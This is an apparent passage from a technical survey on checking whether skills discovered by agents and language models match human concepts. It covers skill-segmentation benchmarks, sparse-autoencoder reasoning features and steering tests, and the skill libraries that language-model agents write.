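With recorded behaviour, an auditor can score the algorithm's labels against human ones instead of relying on pictures. Harvey and colleagues did this for the method introduced earlier, which they call HiSD (Hierarchical Skill Discovery), and for two older methods.

### From frames to labels

HiSD first turns each frame into a list of numbers. In Craftax the numbers summarise the pixels. In Minecraft they come from MineCLIP, a network that relates video to text, so human language may already influence which frames count as similar.

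The next step compares every frame with K prototypes, one for each possible skill. HiSD borrows this step from Xu and Gould (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Action Segmentation*. It looks for the assignment of frames to prototypes that minimises

mismatch + α × switching + λ × imbalance

Mismatch is the total dissimilarity between frames and their prototypes. Switching grows with the number of nearby frames that have different labels. Imbalance measures how far the skills' overall shares differ from a target, usually equal shares. This is only a soft constraint, so a skill can be rare or missing from a run, and the skills can come in any order.

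Suppose an agent fells trees for five frames and passes a table in the third. That frame has a mismatch of 0.5 with the prototype for felling and 0.4 with the one for the table. On similarity alone it would get the table's label. But that would create two switches, and if each costs 0.2, the total rises by 0.4 to save 0.1. All five frames therefore get the same label. (The actual penalty covers every pair of frames within a set distance, not only neighbours.)

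The penalty helps where frames look alike. In Minecraft's first-person view, walking towards a tree looks the same as walking towards stone, so the label has to be inferred from the surrounding frames. For the same reason, a large penalty can eliminate a skill that lasts only a frame or two.

### From labels to a grammar

HiSD then replaces each stretch of identical labels with one symbol, which discards how long the stretch lasted. It joins all the runs into a single string, separated by markers, and applies the Sequitur algorithm. This produces a grammar, a set of named rules that reproduce the string exactly.

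Sequitur reads one symbol at a time. When a pair of neighbouring symbols appears a second time, Sequitur replaces both copies with a rule. When a rule has only one use left, Sequitur deletes the rule and writes its contents back in. No rule may contain the marker between runs.

Suppose two runs both consist of wood (W), table (T), wood and pickaxe (P), with "/" as the marker.

| Symbols read so far | String | Rules |
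|---|---|---|
| W T W P / W T | A W P / A | A → W T |
| W T W P / W T W | B P / B | B → W T W |
| W T W P / W T W P | C / C | C → W T W P |

The second "W T" creates rule A. The next W makes the pair "A W" repeat, which creates rule B. A now appears only inside B, so Sequitur deletes A, and B becomes W T W. The final P triggers the same two steps and leaves a single rule, C. Both runs have the same tree, with C above four skills.

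If we add a third run in which the labelling missed the second stretch of wood, its sequence is W T P. The pair "W T" occurs in this run and inside C, so it gets its own rule, D. C becomes D W P and the third run becomes D P. The missed label creates a second tree and adds a layer to the tree for the two correct runs.

### Two older methods with more help

*CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) splits recordings that include actions into segments. Its network predicts where the first segment ends, gives that segment a code, hides it, and repeats this on what remains. Training favours codes from which a policy can reproduce the recorded actions. The designer sets the number of segments and a typical length, which guards against skills that last one step or cover the whole run.

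In one test, an agent picked up three objects in a row, and CompILE reliably found the boundaries. But its codes mostly stood for places on the grid, whereas the tasks specified types of object. A supervisor might have read a code as "pick up the key" when it meant "go to the top left". In another test, a robot arm touched coloured balls in order. CompILE scored 62% for exact boundaries, and 99.5% when the researchers supplied the correct codes during training.

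*Learning Task Decomposition with Ordered Memory Policy Network* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduces the other method, OMPN. Its network has a stack of memory slots, one for each level of subtask. When a low-level subtask ends, the network expands the one above it into a new low-level subtask.

Harvey and colleagues gave all three methods in the comparison the maximum number of skills, K. HiSD received only that number and the observations. CompILE and OMPN also received the recorded actions and the correct order of subtasks, plus the number of segments per run for CompILE and the depth of the hierarchy for OMPN. The researchers gave HiSD a different advantage by searching a wider range of settings for it. In Minecraft, they set the parameters for CompILE and OMPN by hand, and had to convert the keyboard and mouse inputs into 2,385 separate actions so that those two methods could run.

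The table gives the average IoU over five training runs, with global matching.

| Task | HiSD | CompILE | OMPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax: collect wood and stone, twice each | 58% | 74% | 72% |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, fixed order | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, varying order | 56% | 29% | 21% |
| Craftax: six mixed goals | 53% | 41% | 34% |
| Minecraft: 44 human labels | 12% | 2% | 7% |
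| Minecraft: 14 human labels | 33% | 5% | 8% |

The older methods score higher on the simplest task, which has only two skills, though HiSD's score there varied a lot between training runs. HiSD scores higher on the other tasks despite having less information, but its lead on the mixed goals depends on the measure. The three methods are almost level there on global frame accuracy, at 63% to 65%, probably because collecting wood takes up so many of the frames.

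### Thirty-six trees for one routine

In the fixed-order pickaxe task, the skills come in the same order in all 500 recordings, so the reference labels produce one tree. HiSD's labels produce 36 different trees. When the order varies, the reference labels produce 7 trees and HiSD's produce 47. For the mixed goals, the counts are 5 and 13, and on the simplest task both are 9. OMPN produced at least 391 different trees on every task. Harvey and colleagues counted trees only for each method's training run with the best IoU, so an average run might do worse.

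The fixed-order reference tree is also flat, with one rule covering seven stretches of behaviour. HiSD's trees are twice as deep on average. The player never changed the order in this task, so the alternative orderings that HiSD found must come from the labelling. The researchers attribute the extra depth to these orderings and call the deeper tree more informative, but the extra layers look like a by-product of inconsistent labels, as in the example with three runs.

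In Minecraft, HiSD produced a different tree for each of the 500 runs with either set of labels. The behaviour itself varied, since the recordings came from an imperfect agent that wandered about, and the reference labels also gave 293 and 151 different trees. But HiSD's trees were much larger, averaging 283 nodes with 44 labels, compared with 23 for the reference and 113 for OMPN. With 14 labels they averaged 84, compared with 21 for the reference. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that Sequitur can't allow for labelling errors and treats near-duplicate sequences as different, and they suggest probabilistic grammars instead. The grammar stage would also accept labels from a better segmenter, and *CLOT* (Bueno-Benito and Dimiccoli, 2025) proposes a successor to the one HiSD uses.

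The paper nonetheless describes HiSD's hierarchies as "semantically interpretable". Its evidence is a set of example trees that the researchers read themselves. Some are convincing, including one from the varying-order pickaxe task that matches the reference exactly. Thirty-six trees might also be manageable if most runs shared one or two of them, but the count doesn't show whether they did. The description is hard to accept for Minecraft, because a supervisor would have to read a new tree, usually a large one, for every run.

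*Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) calls its segments semantically meaningful, and the only evidence it offers is a picture of a recording in which a robot gripper moves to a bowl, picks it up and puts it down elsewhere. The cuts are easy to read, but an auditor can't tell from this example how often the same label means the same thing.

### Useful skills that people would cut differently

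HiSD's skills helped agents learn. Harvey and colleagues turned the labels into options, and each grammar rule into a longer option that runs its skills in order. They then gave agents a new Craftax task, making a wooden pickaxe, with a reward of 1 only on completion. Agents limited to primitive actions failed, but those with HiSD's hierarchy came close to the maximum reward within about 30,000 steps, much like agents whose hierarchy came from the reference labels.

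When the skills had no hierarchy and all 500 recordings were available for training the policies, agents using HiSD's skills reached an average reward of 0.97, compared with 0.76 for agents using skills cut at the reference boundaries. The second group's results varied widely, so this is weak evidence that HiSD's cuts are better. But the agents evidently didn't need cuts that matched the reference.

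In Minecraft, agents collected a log half the time with HiSD's hierarchy, every time with the reference hierarchy, and never with primitive actions. The classifiers meant to recognise the end of each skill worked so badly, even for the reference skills, that the researchers relied mainly on time limits. HiSD's learned end points therefore had little effect on when these agents stopped a skill.

Usefulness and agreement with human labels are thus separate properties, although a set of skills can have both. In *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), agents collected objects in a grid, and a natural division has one segment per object. The researchers' own method, LOVE, had a boundary F1 of 0.92, while another method, DDO, scored 0.35 with a minimum skill length of three steps. Yet agents learned new tasks about equally fast with either set of skills when the tasks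 had three objects, as the demonstrations did. With DDO's skills, agents moved towards objects and stopped in seemingly random places, which was enough to help with exploration.

The difference appeared when the tasks grew to five objects. With a reward for each object, agents using DDO's skills needed more than eight times as many steps as agents using LOVE's. With a single reward at the end, only agents using LOVE's skills succeeded. In this case, the boundaries a person would have chosen made the skills easier to reuse in longer tasks.

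### Many sets of skills fit the same recordings

DDO and similar methods search for the skills that make the recorded actions most probable. Very different sets of skills can make those actions equally probable. A separate skill for each whole run can reproduce the recordings perfectly, and so can skills that last one step.

LOVE breaks the tie by penalising long descriptions. The penalty is the number of skill calls in a run multiplied by the average number of bits needed to name a skill. One test used sequences of six coloured patterns, each three frames long. Yellow and blue each made up 40% of the patterns and green 20%, so naming a colour takes about 1.52 bits on average. Describing a sequence takes 9.1 bits if each skill covers a whole pattern and 27.4 bits if each covers one frame. A similar method without the penalty fitted the sequences about equally well but found the boundaries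 less accurately, with an F1 of 0.82 compared with LOVE's 0.91.

In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (finished in 2021, published in 2026), Vereecken, Dickens and Russo studied what such options do once an agent has them. Their agents gathered wood and stone in a small grid to make a hammer. The researchers discovered one set of four options from demonstrations and trained many agents to use it. They then took 100 final runs in which agents reached the same milestones in the same order, and recorded which option was active at each step.

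The options had clear roles. Nearly 60 of the 100 runs began with the fourth option. The first and second seemed to handle different, equally short routes, and the third ran mostly towards the end. A person might have named the stages "make the head" and "make the handle", but would be less likely to treat two routes to the same place as two skills.

When Vereecken and colleagues repeated the discovery with new random seeds, they got quite different options, and the agents reached the milestones in a different order. They explain that many sets of options fit the demonstrations equally well. A name such as "the opening move" therefore applies to one set of options and may have no counterpart in the next. *DDCO* (Krishnan, Fox and colleagues, 2017) found that some starting points give worse results, in which the agent ignores some options, one option dominates, or several do the same job.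 Better initialisation greatly reduced these problems. An auditor should repeat the discovery with several seeds and name only the skills that recur.

### Choices that move the score

The number of skills, K, limits the score before the algorithm processes any data. With three skills and five human labels, two labels are left unpaired and score zero, so global IoU can't exceed 60%. Surplus skills also lower the score because they are left unpaired.

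Harvey and colleagues varied K, the number of skills, on the fixed-order pickaxe task, which has five reference skills. The average of per-run and global IoU was 40% with three or four skills, 78% with five, 47% with six and 76% with seven. They conclude that HiSD tolerates overestimates fairly well, but the drop at six makes this doubtful. They tried only one seed for each value, so the drop could also be chance. They suggest choosing K without human labels, by starting high and reducing it while watching, for example, how often the predicted labels switch. An auditor who instead picks K, or any other setting, by its score against the human labels is using those labels to help create the match.

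The granularity of the human labels can matter as much as the algorithm. HiSD's global IoU is higher with Minecraft's 14 broad labels than with the 44 finer ones, but its per-run IoU is lower, at 43% with the broad labels and 49% with the finer ones. Per-run matching lets one discovered skill count as oak planks in one run and birch planks in another, so it doesn't penalise an algorithm that can't tell them apart. An auditor should choose the granularity before seeing any results, based on what a supervisor needs to distinguish. For example, enforcing a rule against felling one kind of tree requires the finer labels, even if the score is lower.

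The choice of matching can change which method scores higher. In Minecraft with 44 labels, OMPN has a frame accuracy of 54% and HiSD 38% under per-run matching, but HiSD leads by 32% to 29% under global matching. Reporting both scores is useful because the gap between them indicates how much the labels change meaning from run to run. For HiSD's IoU, the gap is two percentage points on the fixed-order pickaxe task and 37 in Minecraft with 44 labels. A supervisor could learn the pickaxe labels once and reuse them with some errors, but would have to relearn what the labels mean for almost every Minecraft run.

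## Look for skills inside a trained network

Labels on a recording can match human labels even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to them. Some researchers therefore look for skills in the network itself, where they can also change a supposed skill and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Four tools

Most of this work studies transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each item in a sequence, and each layer reads the list and adds its results to it. Researchers call this list the residual stream.

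A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a fact from the residual stream, such as which subgoal an agent is pursuing. To score each possible answer, it multiplies each number in the stream by a learned weight and adds up the results. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

A probe needs labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder does not. It learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list x from only a few of them:

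x ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each f is a direction that researchers call a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature. At any one moment, most features have a strength of zero. A person or a language model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and names the feature.

Steering adds a feature's direction f to the residual stream x while the network runs, so that x becomes x + αf. If the feature's name is accurate, a positive α should produce more of the named behaviour and a negative α should produce less.

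### A second network that learns when to switch

Kobayashi and colleagues report the closest match between a network's internal units and units defined by people. Their agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells and must step on certain colours in order. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the run. In a second version, the four-legged robot Ant does the same task on a smaller grid with four colours, and the network controls the force at each of the robot's eight joints.

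The first network is trained on recordings of agents that are given the colours to visit. It learns mainly to predict their next action, and secondarily their next observation. The network isn't given these goals, but in the grid version linear probes could decode the current subgoal from its residual stream. The probes' confidence rose as the agent moved and its destination became clearer.

The researchers then tested whether they could use these subgoals to control the agent. They trained one controller for each subgoal, a matrix U that changes the residual stream e at every step:

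e ← e + Ue

At this stage they used the true subgoal labels, both to train the controllers and to choose which one to apply. Applying the controllers in the right order let the network complete longer tasks, with subgoals in new orders, at a high success rate. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal at the last layer. A layer where an observer can read a subgoal may therefore be a poor place to change it.

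Next they removed the labels. They froze the first network and trained a second one, the metacontroller, to produce the controllers itself. At each step t, an encoder that has seen the whole recording, including what happens later, proposes a new code z̃ₜ. A switching unit sets βₜ, a number between 0 and 1, and the code becomes

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

A decoder then turns zₜ into the controller Uₜ. If the old code is 2 and the proposal is −1, a β of 0 keeps the code at 2, a β of 1 replaces it with −1, and a β of 0.5 gives 0.5. A series of zeros keeps the same controller, and a 1 replaces it with a new one. The switch therefore works much like an option's termination function.

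Training minimises the error in predicting actions plus a penalty, weighted by α, for proposals that differ from a standard bell curve. When β is 0, the proposal has no effect, so it can match the bell curve without worsening the predictions. The metacontroller can therefore keep the penalty low by sending information only when the controller needs to change.

After training, β was nearly always close to 0 or 1, although the objective had no term that required this. It jumped to 1 when the recorded agent changed subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call this division into subgoals "essentially perfect" and show three of Ant's runs as examples. They also report that codes kept their meanings, such as going to the blue cell, in new layouts and with new switching times.

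The result depended on freezing the first network, which made switches line up with the subgoals over a wide range of α. When the researchers trained both networks together, most values of α produced a single switch at the start of the run, so one controller stayed on throughout, like a reward-trained option that never ends. This is probably because a network that is still learning can handle the changes of subgoal by itself, so the metacontroller isn't needed.

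The controllers were also useful for learning. The researchers set a grid task with six subgoals, twice as many as in the recordings, and rewarded only completing the whole sequence. When the pretrained network sampled one action at a time, it had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of success, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from. The researchers instead used what they call internal reinforcement learning, in which a new policy that uses only past information chooses codes instead of actions, and each code stays in force until the next switch. This method reached a high success rate, while ordinary fine-tuning, CompILE and the jointly trained version all failed to learn within a million runs.

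A version that switched controllers at every step also failed. Its success rate was fairly high at first but did not improve with training. Keeping the same controller for longer was essential to learning here, whereas in Liu and Jing's four rooms, agents did about as well when every option stopped after one step.

### The subgoals were there to find

Kobayashi and colleagues built every task from discrete subgoals. The recorded agents finished one subgoal before starting the next, so the data contained clear changes for the metacontroller to detect. The experiment shows that a network can recover subgoals without labels when they exist, but not what the metacontroller would do with behaviour that has no clear boundaries, such as the figure skating on which even trainers disagreed.

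The grid version also shows that what counts as one skill depends on the training data. In the training tasks, colour 0 always comes just before colour 1, colour 2 just before colour 3, and so on up to colour 7. The true labels treat each pair as one subgoal, and the metacontroller's switches matched those labels. A person who watched a single run might instead count each colour as a separate skill.

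Kobayashi and colleagues leave language models to future work. They note that sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for such models, describe the activations at one moment and have no memory, while a metacontroller can keep a controller in place over time. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders to look for skills in language models must therefore decide in advance how long a unit should be, and several have chosen one sentence.

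### Naming the steps of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often with remarks such as "Wait, let me double-check". In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce RISE, a method of searching for skills in this working. They split a small model's solutions to 500 maths problems into steps of about a sentence, recorded the residual stream at the end of each step, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on these records.

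To interpret the features, they had another language model, GPT-5, sort the steps into reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) and other. They found which features were most active in each category and averaged those specific to reflection into one direction. They could then weaken or strengthen the part of the residual stream along this direction.

Without steering, the model's working contained 90.5 reflection steps on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Steering at different strengths produced between 58.6 and 166.9. The direction also worked on other subjects. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, steering one way raised the number of reflection steps from 53.2 to 62.8, and steering the other way lowered it to 45.4.

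This is good evidence that the direction affects how often the model writes steps that GPT-5 classes as reflection. RISE found the features without labels, but the researchers chose and defined the categories beforehand. The features for reflection and backtracking overlapped, and were easier to tell apart from the features for other steps than from each other. In one example, the model gave the same correct answer with two, four or six reflection steps.

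The researchers also searched for a less familiar behaviour, using features that made the model more certain about its next token, and called the result a confidence vector. Steering with it cut reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while the model solved six of the 30 problems instead of seven. Fewer steps began with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and more began with numbers or calculations. A supervisor could describe the change as more confidence or, more worryingly, as less checking, and these results fit both descriptions.

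### Skills the base model already had

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller dictionary. For each of nine reasoning models, they average the residual stream over each sentence and select a sparse autoencoder with 5 to 15 features. A language model names each feature after reading the 100 sentences that activate it most and 100 random sentences from the same group. For one of the models, 14 of the 15 categories matched a label written by a person.

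The categories were also stable across training runs. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder five times from different random starting points, 93.3% of its features had a close match in the other versions, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large dictionaries. An auditor who named the features of one version would probably find nearly all of them in the next. The options that Vereecken and colleagues found, by contrast, changed with the random seed.

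To test what the categories do, the researchers built a hybrid of a base model, which has had no special training in reasoning, and the reasoning model made from it. The hybrid works as follows:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the sparse autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and picks the most active category.
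3. The hybrid steers the base model with a vector for that category, and the base model writes the token.

For reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model on three sets of maths problems. The hybrid from the largest pair did especially well on one set of school-level problems, scoring 95.5%, compared with 69.5% for the base model and 97.2% for the reasoning model. Steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens in these hybrids. For reasoning models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap.

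Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills that the base model already has, while imitation can add new ones. In options terms, reinforcement learning would mostly train the high-level policy. They acknowledge that the low figure for imitation might instead mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the complete hybrid closed about 77% of the gap. With randomly chosen categories, the hybrids closed between 20% and 28%. With random directions in place of the learned vectors, they did worse than the base models alone.

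These tests show that the categories are useful, but are weaker evidence that the names are accurate. The researchers trained each vector to make the base model produce the reasoning model's next token at points where the two disagreed. A vector in a category named for checking might therefore improve the answer in ways that have little to do with checking. Higher accuracy doesn't show whether a person would recognise the named behaviour in the hybrid's working.

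### Three words can set off a "reasoning" feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for cases where the names that researchers give to such features are wrong. They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on text that merely contains words common in reasoning, and remains active when the reasoning is reworded.

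The study covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, it compared written reasoning with ordinary web text and kept the 100 features whose activity differed most. Many studies would call these reasoning features, and they pass the first condition by design.

To test the second condition, the researchers inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into the web text. They added three single words in some trials, and short phrases or words with their usual context in others. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, depending on the combination.

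That range includes weak effects. The combination at the bottom of the range had 23 features out of 100 with a large effect, six with a medium one and 16 with a small one. In Ma and colleagues' main experiments, the share of features with a large effect ranged from 23% to 66%. They also classed each feature by its strongest response to any kind of insertion, which makes a positive result more likely.

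The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples for 248 of the surviving features. For each one, the model proposed a pattern that might activate the feature, wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning that activated the feature most. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on real reasoning. A paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

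None of the 248 features met the researchers' criteria. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

### Why sparse features favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. They imagine that the activations during reasoning have two parts:

h = av₁ + bg

The first part is a cue that is the same every time, such as the word "wait", and lies along a single direction v₁. The second part, g, is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, and it is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. A sparse autoencoder's loss includes a penalty of λ times the total size of the values it uses. Even if its dictionary contains exactly the right directions, it minimizes its loss by shrinking every value towards zero by λ/2 and dropping any value smaller than λ/2.

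For example, if a and b are both 1, the two parts are equally large overall. If the second part is spread over 100 directions, its value along each is typically about 0.1. When λ/2 is 0.3, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but the autoencoder keeps a value in the second part only if it is at least three times its typical size, which happens about 0.3% of the time. The researchers' formula implies that the autoencoder keeps 49% of the cue's energy (the sum of its squared values) but less than 0.3% of the second part's. The researchers prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest values.

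This shows how a feature can separate reasoning from other text almost perfectly while responding only to a word that often accompanies reasoning. The argument assumes that reasoning is spread over many directions. Zhang and colleagues assume the opposite, that each behaviour is a single direction, and that only a few behaviours are active at once. They prove that a sparse autoencoder can then recover those directions. Neither theorem shows which assumption is true of real language models.

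Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still represent reasoning across many features together, or in a way that no single direction can capture. A feature might also respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning. They did not test the autoencoders of Zhang or Venhoff. Their main experiments used dictionaries of 16,384 or 65,536 features applied to individual tokens, while Venhoff's have at most 15 features and are applied to whole sentences. A small dictionary may be less likely to devote a feature to one word, but its features still have to pass the same tests.

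These tests also don't match the definition of a skill. Ma and colleagues split their texts into chunks of 64 tokens and scored each feature by its highest activation in the chunk. This works for features that detect words, but it can't distinguish a feature that activates once from one that stays active for as long as the model is checking its work.

### More than a word

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared steering these features with making the associated words more likely. It tested five strategies, including backtracking and checking an answer by another method. If the features were only about words, making the words more likely should work as well as steering. The paper, which Ma and colleagues cite, is the best evidence against reading every such feature as a cue word.

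Fang and colleagues began with features that raise the probability of words typical of a strategy. They then steered with each remaining feature and kept the one that most often produced the strategy. In the final test, three language models voted on whether the steered text showed the strategy more clearly than unsteered text. Their verdicts matched human judgments 82% of the time.

| Method | Success on AIME problems | Success on GPQA questions |
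|---|---|---|
| Making the strategy's typical words more likely | 41% | 49% |
| Steering with the selected feature | 76% | 87% |

In one example, a model was trying out values of a number m in a maths problem. When the researchers made the word "another" more likely, it wrote "let me check m=another value" and carried on with the same method. When they steered it with a feature for checking by another method, it began to look for a different approach to the problem.

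The comparison isn't conclusive, because forcing a word into a sentence is a clumsy way to change what comes next. Ma and colleagues point out that a feature that makes "wait" more likely could also trigger the model's existing checking habits without representing the checking itself. But steering changed results as well as wording. Fang and colleagues made models continue thinking after wrong answers. On one set of maths problems, one model corrected 21% of its errors with more time alone, and 33% when the researchers also steered it towards a strategy chosen for the problem.

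The study also suggests that the two groups reached such different conclusions because Ma and colleagues selected features by when they were active, while Fang and colleagues selected them by their effect on the output. When Fang and colleagues instead chose features by their activity on typical words, only 27% to 33% of the candidates could control a strategy, compared with 52% to 61% of those chosen by their effect. A feature may therefore be useful for control even if its activity is a poor sign that the model is reasoning. An operator could use such a feature to ask for more checking but not to detect when checking was taking place.

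### One feature, two voices

Even a successful steering test may cover only part of what a feature does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) point out that researchers usually steer with one feature at one typical strength. They propose a grid of tests instead. The columns are different positive and negative strengths. The rows are the feature alone, several features together, and a random direction that disturbs the network to the same degree.

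Their clearest example is a feature in Gemma-2-2B-it, a small language model. The researchers examined the text that activated it most and labelled it as the model's disclaimer that it is an AI, together with comparisons to humans. Without steering, 97.2% of answers to three open-ended questions contained a disclaimer. Moderate negative steering reduced this to 61.1%, as expected from the label. But it also increased the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text remained as varied as normal, so this was not a sign that the model was breaking down.

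In another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, a feature with a similar label did the opposite of what the label suggests. Positive steering cut the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model wrote in a contemplative voice about the nature of thought. This evidence is weaker, because 84 of the 96 answers contained repetitive phrasing, and the usual automatic check for garbled text flagged none of them.

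Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a label based on a feature's most activating text describes when the feature is active but may not describe what it causes. They don't show that such switches are common. They screened the 50 features in Qwen that ranked highest for the behaviour they were studying and found no other coherent examples. These features concern a style of speech rather than reasoning, but researchers often name reasoning features by the same procedure.

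The grid's second row matters to anyone who wants to block a behaviour, because testing one feature at a time can miss damage caused by suppressing several together. In Qwen, suppressing any one of three features left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the researchers suppressed all three at the same strength, some answers kept the outline of a recipe but filled it with meaningless placeholders. Seven of 72 answers had this fault, compared with six of 2,400 with random directions of matching size and none of 360 when other sets of three features were suppressed.

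An operator may also want to steer several behaviours together. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers steered with six directions at once, each linked by a probe to an internal state of the model. One of the six states shifted as predicted in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, five in a model with 30 billion, and four in a model with 235 billion. The researchers report that the directions did not interfere destructively with one another. But some states failed to shift as predicted in the larger models too, so an auditor should test controls together as well as separately.

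### Three tests for a feature called "reflection"

Before trusting a feature named "reflection", an auditor should insert the words that activate it into text that contains no reflection, such as a recipe that says "wait for the butter to melt" and "double the sugar". If the feature still activates, it may only be detecting those words. The auditor should also insert equally unexpected words unrelated to reflection, to check that the disruption alone isn't causing the response.

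The paraphrase test removes the typical wording of reflection but keeps the reflection itself. The auditor takes a passage such as "Wait, let me double-check: 7 × 8 is 56, so the total is right" and rewrites it as "Seven eights make 56, which agrees with the total above". If the feature tracks reflection, it should stay active, because the second version still checks the total. Someone who can't see the activations should confirm that each paraphrase still contains the check, so that a feature doesn't fail the test for being inactive on text without reflection.

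An intervention then tests whether the feature has the effect its name describes. The auditor should steer at several strengths in both directions, compare the results with random directions of the same size, and check whether answers to unrelated questions get worse. For a feature named "reflection", the auditor could plant an arithmetic mistake early in the model's working and measure how often the model finds it, because counting how often it writes "wait" isn't enough. If steering makes the model talk more about checking but not catch more mistakes, "reflection" is the wrong name for the feature.

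The same approach works for the internal controllers. While the agent is heading for the red cell, an auditor can switch to the controller for blue and see whether the agent turns towards the blue cell. The auditor can then repeat the test from many positions and with walls in different places.

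## Examine the subtasks and skill libraries that language models write

Language models write their skills in words and code. A reader can guess what a function called is_prime does from its name, without a probe or a video, so these skills look like human concepts before anyone has tested them. The open questions are whether an agent follows the steps it writes down and whether it ever reuses a stored skill.

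### Steps in plain words

If someone asks a language model how to make a stone pickaxe, it will probably list much the same steps as a person would, such as collecting wood, building a bench and making a wooden pickaxe. This is unsurprising, because the model learned from text in which people describe how they do things. We can't tell from this resemblance how finely the model will divide a task, or whether an agent will act on the list.

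*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that write and run control programs for robots. It suggests training robots on short segments of behaviour, and divides placing a cup on a saucer into six: grasp the handle, lift the cup, carry it over the saucer, lower it until it touches, let go, and withdraw the arm. A person might describe the same task as one or two steps. To compare a model's steps with human ones, researchers would have to fix the level of detail and then ask several people to divide the same task.

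Models also differ in whether they group commands into scripts. Wang and colleagues asked two models to control a pair of robot arms live. The instructions called for one command at a time but let the models write their own tools. GPT-6-astra issued each command separately, while Fable 5.1 wrote scripts that issued 99% of its commands. An observer who treated each call as one step would divide the same kind of task very differently for the two models.

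Written steps help a supervisor predict an agent only if the agent acts on them. In one SEAR experiment, Claude Opus 5 had 12 hours to practise spelling a word by arranging letters with robot arms. It knocked the S off the table in the fourth hour. From then on, it wrote in its description of the scene that it could not complete the word because the S was missing, but it carried on for another 7.5 hours and 62 attempts. A supervisor who read the description would have understood the state of the table and probably expected the agent to stop.

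Written procedures can also change what an agent does. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent improve skills by following a written procedure, which it could also revise. Under the original procedure, when a revised skill scored the same as its predecessor, the agent chose the revision in 83% of cases. A later version of the procedure required evidence that the revision had made progress on the failure it was meant to fix, and the agent then chose the revision in 54% of ties. A reader of the new rule would expect a drop, although this result doesn't show that the agent always followed the rule.

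Mathematics allows a more direct check, because researchers can compare the pieces a system writes with its finished proof. LEGO-Prover turns proofs in ordinary language into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can verify. It first asks a language model to suggest lemmas (small intermediate results) that might be useful and to rewrite the proof as a series of steps. It then retrieves lemmas from its library and writes the formal proof. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (*LLM Library Learning Fails*, 2025) examined 189 successful proofs by GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Thirteen contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and 47 contained the name of one.

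To detect edited copies, the researchers calculated what share of a lemma they would have to delete or replace for the rest to appear, in order, in the proof. Retrieved lemmas needed less editing than lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved. The system therefore seems to draw on its lemmas sometimes, though similar text doesn't prove that the model needed them.

None of these three studies asked people to divide the same tasks into steps, so they offer almost no evidence on whether the agents' steps match the ones people would choose. They do offer some evidence on whether agents follow what they write.

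### How a library grows

A step becomes a skill when an agent saves it for later use. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, saves a program when it judges that the program has completed its task. A later program for building a workbench can then call a saved program for collecting wood instead of repeating its instructions. Because one success is enough, Voyager can save a program that works only in a dense forest, or one that it will never need again.

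Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, add a requirement that the code must repeat. Their system, LILO, works in rounds:

1. A language model writes programs to solve tasks, and a systematic search looks for further solutions.
2. A compression program called Stitch finds fragments that recur in the solutions and turns them into functions.
3. A language model gives each function a name and a description.
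4. The next round begins with the enlarged library.

Stitch looks for the function f that minimises

|f| + Σ |π rewritten with f|

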